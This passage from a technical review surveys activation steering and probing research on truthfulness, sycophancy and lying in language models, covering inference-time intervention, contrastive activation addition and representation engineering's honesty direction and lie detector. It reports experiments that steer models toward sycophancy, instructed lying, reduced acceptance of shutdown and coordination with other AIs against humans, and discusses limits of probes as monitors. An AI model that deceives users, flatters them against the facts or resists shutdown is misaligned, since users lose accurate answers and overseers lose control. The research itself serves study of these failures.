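The method needs only one pair of prompts and no optimisation. But because it doesn't average over many pairs, accidental differences between the two prompts end up in the vector too. This may help explain why the early demonstrations were so sensitive to details. "Anger" minus "Calm" made the model's text angrier, but the lower-case version had little effect. "Love" worked poorly unless the researchers subtracted another vector from it. They spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model write in French and did not find one.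 Most of their published examples were the best of three attempts, as they disclosed.

Early work mainly targeted topics and sentiment. At the best layer, adding a wedding vector made the model mention weddings in more than 90% of its completions, up from about 2% without steering. Adding a vector for the word "worst" made sentences from negative restaurant reviews more probable relative to those from positive ones. These targets were easy to score by counting words or using existing labels, and had little to do with safety.

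A later version of the paper tested toxicity, which is closer to a safety problem. It used OPT, an older base model from Meta, and Llama 3:

| Model and method | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unchanged | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT, prompting | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| OPT, activation addition | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3, unchanged | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
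| Llama 3, activation addition | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

Steering made OPT's output somewhat less toxic, but also less fluent and less relevant. It reduced toxicity only slightly in Llama 3, which was less toxic to begin with. Prompting made OPT worse on all three measures, but this is weak evidence against prompting in general because OPT was not trained to follow instructions.

### Inference-time intervention

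In June 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues used steering to make models answer questions more truthfully (*Inference-Time Intervention*). Four of the five authors had worked on the Othello model. The team wanted to close the gap between what a model's activations contain and what it writes. Like Burns and colleagues, they worried that training on human ratings could reward deception.

Li and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. From its reference answers they made 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B on every pair and trained a separate linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They reported a difference of 40% between probe accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own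 answers. This figure overstates how much information about the truth is present in the model's activations but missing from its answers, because a probe can reach 50% accuracy by guessing between two labels, while free-text answers have no such baseline.

The intervention applies only to the heads with the most accurate probes, which limits disruption to the rest of the model. In each selected head, the direction is the difference in means between true and false answers. As the model generates each token, the method changes the head's output x to

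x + α · σ · θ

where θ is the direction scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. The team settled on 48 of the model's 1,024 heads and α = 15. That is a very large shift for a single head, but it affects fewer than 5% of them. The added vector is always the same, so developers can store it in the model's weights and run the steered model at almost no extra cost.

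Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers for truth and for whether they were informative. The second grade matters because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The benchmark's main score multiplies the two rates, so dividing it by the truthful rate gives the approximate share of informative answers in the last column:

| Model and method | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative |
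|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, unchanged | 31.6% | 30.5% | 97% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 77% |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 100% |
| LLaMA-7B, intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% | 89% |
| LLaMA-7B, examples and intervention | 53.5% | 51.4% | 96% |
| Alpaca, unchanged | 32.7% | 32.5% | 99% |
| Alpaca, intervention | 66.6% | 65.1% | 98% |
| Vicuna, unchanged | 55.6% | 51.5% | 93% |
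| Vicuna, intervention | 88.6% | 74.0% | 84% |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B further trained to follow instructions. The intervention doubled Alpaca's score with almost no loss of informativeness. Vicuna became the most truthful of the models, but about one in six of its answers was uninformative, up from about one in fourteen. As the researchers increased α, LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score rose and then fell.

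For LLaMA-7B, putting a few correctly answered questions in the prompt worked as well as the intervention and kept every answer informative. Combining the two gave the best result, although the intervention then added only two points to the main score. All the LLaMA results used 5% of the benchmark's questions for training or examples. In the same experiment, the intervention raised how often LLaMA-7B gave a true answer the highest probability among several options only from 25.7% to 25.9%, so some of the improvement in its written answers may come from greater caution. Alpaca and Vicuna improved by four to six points on that measure, so caution probably does not explain their whole gain.

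The team also compared different directions. They used half the questions at a time to find them and chose the best strength for each. LLaMA-7B's main score was 42.3% with the difference in means, 34.8% with the directions the probes had learned, 33.4% with CCS, and 31.2% with random directions. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's argument, made a few months later, that the best direction for classifying statements need not be the best one for changing a model's behaviour.

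The directions partly transferred to other benchmarks. Without further tuning, they raised LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand what the intervention does to the model's internal representations, or that the intervention alone could ensure truthful answers. They also did not test it on a deceptive model.

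### Reliability on individual prompts

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a vector may work on some inputs but have a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors made from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the intended effect on average, but results varied widely between samples and were often the opposite of what was intended. No type of prompt was clearly best, and different types often produced vectors pointing in different directions.

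Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the activation differences in the training data point the same way. Suppose two contrast pairs give differences of (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the differences are instead (1, 5) and (1, −5), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only about 0.2. That average describes neither pair well, and there may be no single direction for the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports that agreement with the average predicts how well steering works, so researchers can check for one likely cause of failure before steering a model.

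### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with the standard ways of controlling a model. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two instruction-following models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 ÷ (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, while a zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detected the concepts in text:

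| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means was excellent for detecting concepts but far behind prompting for steering. The gap was wider for the linear probe, whose direction was good for reading activations but nearly useless for changing behaviour. Prompting also improved sharply with model size, from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means changed little.

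By October 2026, newer steering methods had overtaken prompting on scores of this kind. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attempts to bypass refusals. Every activation-steering method that beat the better of two prompting methods at expressing the target concepts also caused more side effects overall. On the smaller model, a recent method called A-PSR raised the concept grade by 1.31 points and lowered relevance to the instruction by 0.48, while prompting raised the grade by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. When the researchers switched from English to four other languages, prompting kept all of its overall improvement, while difference in means kept 46%.

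These results are strong evidence against simple steering as a general way to control a chat model. They are weaker evidence about refusal or lying, because the concepts came from automatically generated labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. An experiment on whether a direction affects lying also requires the direction to change the behaviour consistently without general damage to the model, rather than to outperform prompting. The failures on individual inputs are therefore a more serious problem for such experiments than a low rank on a benchmark.

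### The order of tools and targets

In late 2023, researchers extended steering to more safety-relevant behaviours. Zou and colleagues applied representation engineering to honesty and other concepts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged activation differences over many contrast pairs.

| Date | Model | Target | Source of the vector or edit |
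|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | GPT-2, 117 million weights | Exact sentences, sentiment | Optimisation |
| October 2022 | Othello model | Pieces on the board | Optimisation |
| March 2023 | Maze agent | Cheese, top-right corner | Difference between two inputs |
| May 2023 | GPT-2-XL | Topics, sentiment | Difference between two prompts |
| June 2023 | LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna | Truthful answers | Difference in means in selected heads |
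| October 2023 | Mainly chat models | Honesty and other concepts | Several contrast-based methods |
| December 2023 | Llama 2 Chat | Sycophancy and other behaviours | Average over many contrast pairs |

Researchers used subtraction on topics and sentiment before they used it on sycophancy, which fits the view that a convenient tool drew them towards safety targets. But the maze team took its idea from research on truth and was writing about deception before it had steered a language model. Turner and colleagues also describe inference-time intervention as an independent development, so its focus on truthfulness did not simply follow from their work on steering models towards the topic of weddings.

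## Sycophancy vectors in Llama 2

In summer 2023, Nina Rimsky, who now publishes as Nina Panickssery, applied steering by subtraction to sycophancy. She first wrote a forum post about a base model, then one about a chat model in August, and released a paper with five co-authors in December. She started the work in the MATS training programme, where Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored her.

### Ready-made contrast pairs

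Sycophancy was a convenient target because material for contrast pairs was already available. In 2022, Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, along with large sets of multiple-choice questions that language models had written. In the sycophancy questions, users describe themselves and state a view, and the question asks whether the model agrees. For example, one user is Alex Nguyen, a 38-year-old doctoral student at MIT who thinks private firms have too much influence over research on language processing. The sycophantic answer is the one that matches the user's view, so adding each answer to a separate copy of the question gives a contrast pair.

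Agreeing with Alex Nguyen is not clearly flattery, however. Rimsky cited the Anthropic paper as evidence that sycophancy increases with both model size and training on human ratings. A reader objected that the paper's own graph shows an increase with size but no clear effect of that training, and that the largest base model was among the least sycophantic models of its size. The reader argued that much of this "sycophancy" is just accurate prediction, because text with a particular bias usually continues with the same bias. Another commenter replied that a later paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), has data suggesting that training on ratings can make sycophancy worse.

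### The first post

In *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, Rimsky sampled 5,000 pairs from the Anthropic data and ran the base model Llama 2 7B on both texts in each pair. She recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 29 of 32 and averaged the differences between the paired texts' activations. This took about 30 minutes on one GPU. She then added or subtracted multiples of the resulting vector as the model generated text.

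Her main test was TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions that Li and colleagues had used for inference-time intervention. Adding the sycophancy vector clearly lowered the model's performance, and subtracting it raised it. With the vector added, for example, the model answered that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill you, but it answered that you would be fine when the vector was subtracted.

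Rimsky also tested questions that GPT-4 had written to elicit sycophancy. The vector worked on average, but less strongly than on TruthfulQA, which is odd because the vector was made from sycophancy data. In one question, a stockbroker who believed in the free market asked whether the stock market should be strictly regulated. The model favoured some regulation whether she added or subtracted the vector.

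### Does a shared direction mean a shared cause?

Rimsky distinguished two kinds of sycophancy. In opinion sycophancy, a model agrees with the user on a question that has no correct answer, such as a political one. In dishonest sycophancy, it goes along with a user's apparent belief that it recognises as false, for instance by telling a flat-earther that the Earth is flat.

Her vector came from questions of opinion but changed how truthfully the model answered questions of fact. She inferred that opinion sycophancy and dishonest sycophancy partly share a cause. She proposed that a model has one main representation of the world and a separate representation of how particular people's beliefs differ from it, and that both kinds of sycophancy involve a shift towards modelling people's beliefs. She argued that if a model instead stored many independent representations of the world, there would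 be no reason for more opinion sycophancy to bring more dishonest sycophancy.

The evidence for this was thin. TruthfulQA questions don't usually state the user's beliefs, so a wrong answer may reflect a popular misconception rather than sycophancy. Three of the published answers with the vector added begin "The answer is, of course", followed by the popular answer, so the vector may partly represent a confident tone. An averaged vector can also combine unrelated behaviours. Suppose one coordinate of the activations controls agreement with the user and another controls the repetition of popular beliefs. Adding a vector of (3, 1) would increase both.

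Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the idea more directly. They built conversations in which a user pushes back after an assistant has either corrected a false claim or declined to take sides on an opinion. Giving in is factual sycophancy in the first case and opinion sycophancy in the second. They trained linear probes on one kind and tested them on both, with these AUROC scores:

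| Model and kind of sycophancy tested | Probe trained on the same kind | Probe trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, factual | 98% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 12B, opinion | 93% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 91% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinion | 92% | 61% |

The steering results were similar. In Gemma, the factual and opinion vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points but the rate of factual sycophancy by only 11. Rimsky's inference could therefore be roughly right for one model and wrong for another, so it needs to be tested on each new model. The experiment does not quite cover dishonest sycophancy, because GPT-5-mini wrote the initial corrections, and Llama and Gemma may not have been able to identify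 every claim as false.

A sycophancy vector may also partly represent agreement in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B by presenting both sides of each topic. When the prompt asked the model to act as a friend having a casual chat, it agreed that cats are better than dogs and also that dogs are better than cats. Buchan subtracted the average activation before the model agreed from the average before it disagreed, and steered with the result. This reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but also by 14% on true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Before steering, the model had agreed with both groups of statements more than 90% of the time. With a neutral prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with true statements fell from 100% to 70%.

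Buchan's vector reduced both sycophancy and justified agreement, though it reduced sycophancy much more. Evaluations that use only false or disputable claims would miss the drop in justified agreement. The vector came from the model's own agreement and disagreement rather than from the Anthropic questions, so this is not a direct retest of Rimsky's. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar point about measurement, counting a reply as sycophantic only if the user has given some cue, the model has shifted towards the user, and the answer is worse as a result.

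### From the base model to the chat model

On 9 August 2023, in *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, Rimsky repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained on human ratings. She made a separate vector for each layer from 21 to 28. The model called eating dessert for every meal "a great idea" when she added a vector, and respectfully disagreed when she subtracted it. Claude 2 and GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions, and the grades fell as she increased the vector's multiplier.

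Rimsky proposed that the model contains a high-level "decision node" that controls whether it prioritises sounding good to the user or describing reality honestly. She based this on how easily a change at a single layer could alter the behaviour. This is weak evidence, because Turner and colleagues had found it just as easy to steer GPT-2-XL towards weddings. Finding such a node would require identifying the components that compute it and testing what happens without them.

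The post also reported that subtracting the vector sometimes caused factual errors, which Rimsky attributed to the model becoming more disagreeable in general. In one example, the steered model denied that all positive numbers are positive, although it also got that question wrong without steering.

Most of the charts compared adding the vector with subtracting it, and a commenter asked where the post showed an improvement over the unsteered model. Rimsky then tested the unsteered model as well and reported that subtracting the vector had much less effect than adding it. This was an important limitation because the safety application depends on subtraction, and later studies found the same limitation.

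### Contrastive activation addition

In their December paper, Rimsky and colleagues turned the procedure into a general method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA averages over hundreds of pairs of prompts, whereas activation addition had used one pair.

Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question followed by either the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour or the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. The steering vector for a layer is

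v = average over all questions of [a(question, target letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

where a is the residual stream activation at the position of the answer letter. To steer, the researchers add a multiple of v at every token position after the user's prompt.

The letters can introduce error because "A" and "B" produce different activations whatever they stand for. Suppose choosing the sycophantic answer adds (2, 0) to the activation and choosing A instead of B adds (0, 3). The difference within a pair is then (2, 3) when the sycophantic answer is A and (2, −3) when it is B. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the average difference is (2, 0), and the effect of the letter disappears.

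The team thought a single letter could reveal sycophancy because a model that has just chosen an answer is ready to justify it. They checked this by adding an answer letter to a question and letting Llama 2 7B Chat continue. In one case, a Sikh user called Harjit asked which of two statements about Sikh teachings the model agreed with more. After the sycophantic letter, the model continued, "As a Sikh, I completely agree". It had adopted the user's identity instead of agreeing as an assistant, which fits the suggestion that these questions partly measure how well a model continues a given point of view.

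The final version of the paper covers seven behaviours:

- cooperating with other AI systems against human interests
- corrigibility, or accepting changes to its goals
- hallucination, or making things up
- preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones
- "survival instinct", which the team scored so that a higher number means more acceptance of being shut down
- sycophancy
- refusal

Some of the questions came from Anthropic's datasets, and Claude 2 and GPT-4 wrote others, including those for hallucination and refusal. The team used 290 to 1,000 pairs to make each vector and kept 50 questions for testing.

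To choose a layer, Rimsky and colleagues steered one layer at a time with a constant multiplier. The middle layers worked best, and the main experiments on the 7B chat model use layer 13 of 32. Rimsky's earlier posts had used much later layers. Vectors from the base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15, so some of what these vectors change must have existed before chat training.

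### Weak results for sycophancy

The researchers measured the effects in two ways. On multiple-choice questions, they recorded the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. For open-ended questions, they removed the answer options and had GPT-4 grade the model's replies from 0 to 10. An earlier version of the paper had used Claude 2 as the grader. For Llama 2 7B Chat, multipliers of −1, 0 and +1 gave these results:

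| Behaviour | Choice, −1 | Choice, 0 | Choice, +1 | Open, −1 | Open, 0 | Open, +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Immediate rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Acceptance of shutdown | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
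| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

CAA clearly changed most of the behaviours, but on multiple-choice questions it had the least effect on sycophancy, the behaviour the project began with. Adding the sycophancy vector even made the model less likely to choose the sycophantic answer. In open-ended replies the vector did increase sycophancy, but only from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10. The refusal vector had a strong effect on multiple-choice questions but none on open-ended replies. A vector that works in the format it came from may therefore do little in ordinary conversation.

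The sycophancy vector worked no better in the larger model, Llama 2 13B Chat. Without a system prompt, multipliers of −1, 0 and +1 gave multiple-choice sycophancy scores of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding and subtracting the vector both made the model slightly less sycophantic. With only 50 test questions, differences this small could be chance, but they don't support the idea that the vector controls sycophancy in this setting. The corresponding scores for refusal were 0.56, 0.78 and 0.86.

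The link with truthfulness also weakened. Subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13B model's score on a two-option version of TruthfulQA from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57. Subtraction made no difference in the "misconceptions" category, where one might expect the clearest gain. Rimsky and colleagues called the effect small and said it needed more investigation. Subtraction also reduced the average probability of the correct answer on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, from 0.63 to 0.58, a larger change than the gain on TruthfulQA.

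### The dispute over fine-tuning

In a comment on the August post, Alex Turner wrote that Rimsky seemed to have reduced sycophancy beyond whatever Meta's own fine-tuning had achieved. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this was much evidence about fine-tuning. He replied that Meta had probably not tried to train away such obvious sycophancy, and that the training would have worked if it had.

The team tested this for *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), a forum post of 2 January that Turner wrote. They fine-tuned the model on the same multiple-choice questions that had produced the vector, either towards the sycophantic letters or away from them. Claude 2 then judged how many open-ended replies were sycophantic:

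| Fine-tuning | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophancy | 6% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| None | 1% | 8% | 22% |
| Away from sycophancy | 2% | 2% | 10% |

The vector increased sycophancy more than fine-tuning did, and combining the two increased it further. Turner concluded that steering works better than fine-tuning on the same data. But Greenblatt's claim had been about reducing sycophancy, and a commenter pointed out that fine-tuning had nearly eliminated it, so steering could not measurably reduce it further. Turner replied that he had predicted the benefits of the two methods would add up, not that steering would do better, and that this test could not show whether they did because both methods had brought sycophancy close to zero. He offered to repeat the experiment on harder questions and edited the post to no longer single out Greenblatt.

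Both sides were partly right about the reduction. The results fit Greenblatt's prediction, but only 8% of the original replies were sycophantic, so the test cannot show whether combining two methods works better than using one.

They also disagreed about whether the comparison was fair, because the fine-tuned model had been trained to choose letters but was graded on its free text. Greenblatt thought this was an unnatural way to fine-tune and expected more natural training to work better. Turner argued in *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* that the two methods differ in kind, because a model learns nothing more from a question once fine-tuning has made it certain to choose A, whereas subtraction can still extract a difference as long as the model's activations after A and after B are not identical. Commenters replied that other forms of training might provide much of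 the same benefit, for example by giving more weight to answers to which the model initially assigns low probability, or by training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The final version of the paper makes the January result look less secure. In the January post, the fine-tuned models reached more than 95% accuracy on new multiple-choice questions. In the final paper, fine-tuning towards sycophancy reached only 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while fine-tuning towards each of the other six behaviours reached at least 84%. The model fine-tuned towards sycophancy scored 0.00 for sycophancy in open-ended replies, both with and without the vector, so the combined increase from fine-tuning and the vector seen in January did not reappear.

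Fine-tuning against sycophancy on multiple-choice questions lowered the score in that format from 0.69 to 0.29, while subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.54. In open-ended replies, fine-tuning left the score at 0.58 and subtraction lowered it to 0.26. Steering therefore transferred better to free text, although all of these open-ended scores are close to the bottom of a ten-point scale. Rimsky and colleagues note that they did not optimise the fine-tuning settings.

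The comparison with prompting also had problems. In the January post, putting sycophantic examples in the prompt raised the 13B model's sycophancy more than the vector did, and non-sycophantic examples seemed to raise it too. One author agreed that the examples were poorly suited to the test. The same author later called it an oversight that every experiment had used the system prompt "You are a helpful, honest and concise assistant", which told the model to be honest. In a future replication, the author would vary the system prompt for the prompting comparison and otherwise leave it empty. The final paper includes results without a system prompt, among them the weak ones for the 13B model.

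Researchers were still comparing steering with finetuning and prompting in 2025. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) analysed steering as an approximation to changing a model's weights, and examined how much is lost because most steering methods make only linear changes. *On representation steering* (2025) recommended always starting with a simple prompting baseline.

### Controlling sycophancy in both directions

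*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to other character traits, presenting vectors for monitoring and controlling them. Baez and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that steering is most effective in the middle third of a model's layers, where the CAA sweeps on Llama 2 7B Chat had also peaked.

Adding and subtracting the vector both reduced sycophancy in Llama 2, and this strange pattern appeared again in newer models. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, wanted a single setting that could gradually raise or lower sycophancy, since a model that never agrees is not very useful either. They compared CAA with other methods on three models and three datasets. On one dataset, Gemma 2 9B gave sycophantic answers 61% of the time without steering. CAA lowered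 this to 52% at settings of +80 and −80, but raised it to 87% at +120 and 65% at +180.

They summarised such results with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the behaviour always rises with the setting and about 0 if there is no consistent trend. CAA averaged −0.12 and the new method +0.92. CAA's best setting for each test still reduced sycophancy by an average of 13.2 points, close to the new method's 15.4. The new method's main advantage was that users could predict the effect of changing the setting.

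Their method uses 200 pairs of prompts to find a group of directions, 100 or 150 depending on the model, along which the differences between sycophantic and honest prompts vary most. It then rescales each activation h instead of adding a vector:

new h = μ + β² · (part of h − μ along those directions) + β · (the rest of h − μ)

Here μ is the average difference between the paired activations and β is the setting, with 1 meaning no steering. At β = 1.5, the first part grows by a factor of 2.25 and the rest by 1.5. Values above 1 generally made the models more honest, and values below 1 made them more sycophantic. This is hard to interpret as a direction for sycophancy, because the formula scales whatever lies along those directions, whichever way it points, and also changes everything else. Chen and colleagues say they make no claim about the mechanism.

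Reducing sycophancy also remained harder than increasing it. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested CAA on models that have access to stored notes about the user and may defer to beliefs in them, a situation Rimsky had not considered. They made a vector from 100 pairs for each of four open models. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a filter that removed or reworded some of the notes, subtracting the vector lowered sycophancy from 35.80% to 31.32%. The difference was not statistically significant under any of the three language models that judged the answers.

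Once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests, subtracting the vector did not significantly reduce deference to false beliefs in any of 600 comparisons across the four models, but adding it significantly increased deference in two of the models under all three judges. Sharma and colleagues did not check whether subtraction also reduced agreement with true statements, so the small drop in Llama could partly reflect the general disagreement that Buchan found.

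## Honesty and instructed lying in chat models

A truth probe classifies statements no matter who wrote them, whereas a model lies only when it gives an answer that it represents as false. In autumn 2023, two overlapping teams studied lying by telling chat models to be dishonest and comparing their activations with those from honest runs. *Representation Engineering*, which Zou and colleagues released in October, covers honesty along with power-seeking, emotion, harmfulness and other topics. Three of its 21 authors, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), followed in November with *Localizing Lying in Llama*, a search for the parts of Llama 2 that turn a true answer into a false one.

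### Reading concepts and functions

Zou and colleagues start from a whole behaviour and look for the activity that accompanies it, an approach they call top-down. They distinguish concepts from functions. A concept is something a model can judge in a text, such as truthfulness or risk. A function is a process the model carries out, such as lying or seeking power. Their reading method has three steps:

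1. Choose texts and a task. For a concept, show the model a text and ask about it, with a prompt that ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". For a function, tell the model to perform it in one run and to do the opposite in another, for example by pretending to be an honest or a dishonest person.
2. Record activations. For a concept, take them at the last token of the prompt. For a function, take them at every token of the reply, since the model has to carry out the function each time it produces a token.
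3. Subtract the activations in pairs and use PCA to find the direction along which the differences vary most, the "reading vector". The dot product of this vector with a new activation gives a score.

Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. For concepts, the pairs can be random and unlabelled, because PCA treats (4, 1) and (−4, −1) as points on the same line. The team still used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and decide which end of the line means "true".

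Functions need an extra step because every difference points the same way, from dishonest to honest. Suppose four pairs give the differences (4, 1), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −1). PCA normally subtracts the average first, here (4, 0), which leaves variation only in the second coordinate, so it finds the wrong direction, (0, 1). Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference. In this example, that makes the average zero, and PCA finds (1, 0).

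With so few examples, PCA sometimes finds a superficial feature instead. The team reports that this may make a small fraction of runs much less accurate than average.

### The TruthfulQA gap

The paper's main evidence about truthfulness comes from a version of TruthfulQA in which the model must pick the one correct answer from several. The paper compares three methods. Standard scoring picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability as a reply. The second method, a heuristic that uses only prompting, has the model describe how truthful each option is with one of seven phrases, then converts the probabilities of those phrases into a score. The third method reads the model's activations.

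| Llama 2 chat model | Standard scoring | Prompting heuristic | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The ranges cover three sources of training examples: school science questions, a handful of question-answer pairs that Llama 2 itself wrote, and six sample questions from the benchmark's usual prompt. The similar results from these unrelated sources are good evidence that the direction generalises. Zou and colleagues went further and attributed most of the low standard scores to dishonesty, meaning that the models knowingly gave answers that conflict with their internal concept of truth.

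The gap does not show this, because the methods measure different things. Standard scoring measures how probable a particular wording is as a reply. The team added up the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, so three extra tokens with a probability of 50% each make an answer eight times less probable, whether or not it is true. The other two methods show the model an answer and ask it to assess whether the answer is true, so a model can assign a high probability to the wording of a popular misconception and still rate it as false. For the 70B model, asking for this assessment accounts for 29 of the 40 points between standard scoring and the best reading result, without any access to activations.

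The 7B model provides the strongest evidence of hidden knowledge, since the heuristic barely helped it and reading added more than 20 points. But a small model may just be bad at expressing its judgement in seven set phrases. To show that it lied, the researchers would have needed to find it asserting a falsehood in its own reply and rejecting the same falsehood under neutral questioning.

Another of the paper's experiments casts doubt on how stable the internal concept is. When the prompt included a user's suggested answer, which should not change a model's belief, reading accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 53.9% to 37.9% in the 7B model and from 64.3% to 58.1% in the 70B model. Reading at the tokens of the word "truthfulness", instead of at the end of the prompt, nearly removed the effect in the 7B model but not in the 70B model, where accuracy at one of those tokens fell from 61.8% to 49.9%.

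### The honesty direction and lie detector

To study honesty as a function, Zou and colleagues took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and placed each one after an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person. The resulting vector distinguished the two instructions on new examples with more than 90% accuracy. However, both runs used the same true statement, so the training data contained no lies. Because a true statement is consistent with the honest instruction but violates the dishonest one, a direction for obedience would separate the runs just as well.

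The team built a lie detector by adding up the negated honesty scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. In one demonstration, a student who got a D− has thrown out the teacher's gradebook and must now report the grade. The model first answered that it would admit to the D−. When told that it had to avoid a bad grade, it answered that it would claim a B+, and the detector's scores rose. The detector also responded to hallucinations and to phrases in which the model only discussed lying, such as "too high that it would raise suspicion". This suggests that it partly detects lying as a topic. The paper gives examples of the detector's output but no error rate, and leaves a full evaluation to later work.

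In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the honesty direction in Llama 3.3 70B. Used as a probe, it separated true replies from the falsehoods of characters such as conspiracy theorists with an AUROC of 92%, or 82% when both kinds of reply followed the same character prompt. They then tested whether the probe confused obedience with honesty. A prompt asked for a sum in square brackets, and they compared the probe's scores for a correct answer in the wrong brackets and a wrong answer in the right ones. The AUROC was 7%, meaning the probe almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer as more honest. It wasn't tracking obedience alone, because it scored perfectly on a test in which a character privately held a false belief. But the bracket result is a reason to worry about using the probe to monitor a model that follows harmful instructions.

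Zou and colleagues also used such directions to change behaviour. Subtracting the honesty vector made a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain place it in the United States, and adding the vector made a model that had been told to lie give the right answer. On TruthfulQA, scored in the standard way, they compared four methods:

| Method | 7B chat | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|
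| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Fine-tuned adapters | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The method computes a separate contrast vector for each input. It runs the same text with "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer" and adds a multiple of the difference in activations, which takes more than three times as much computation. The adapters are small sets of extra weights trained to produce similar changes without the additional runs. Prompting the models to be truthful did not raise their scores.

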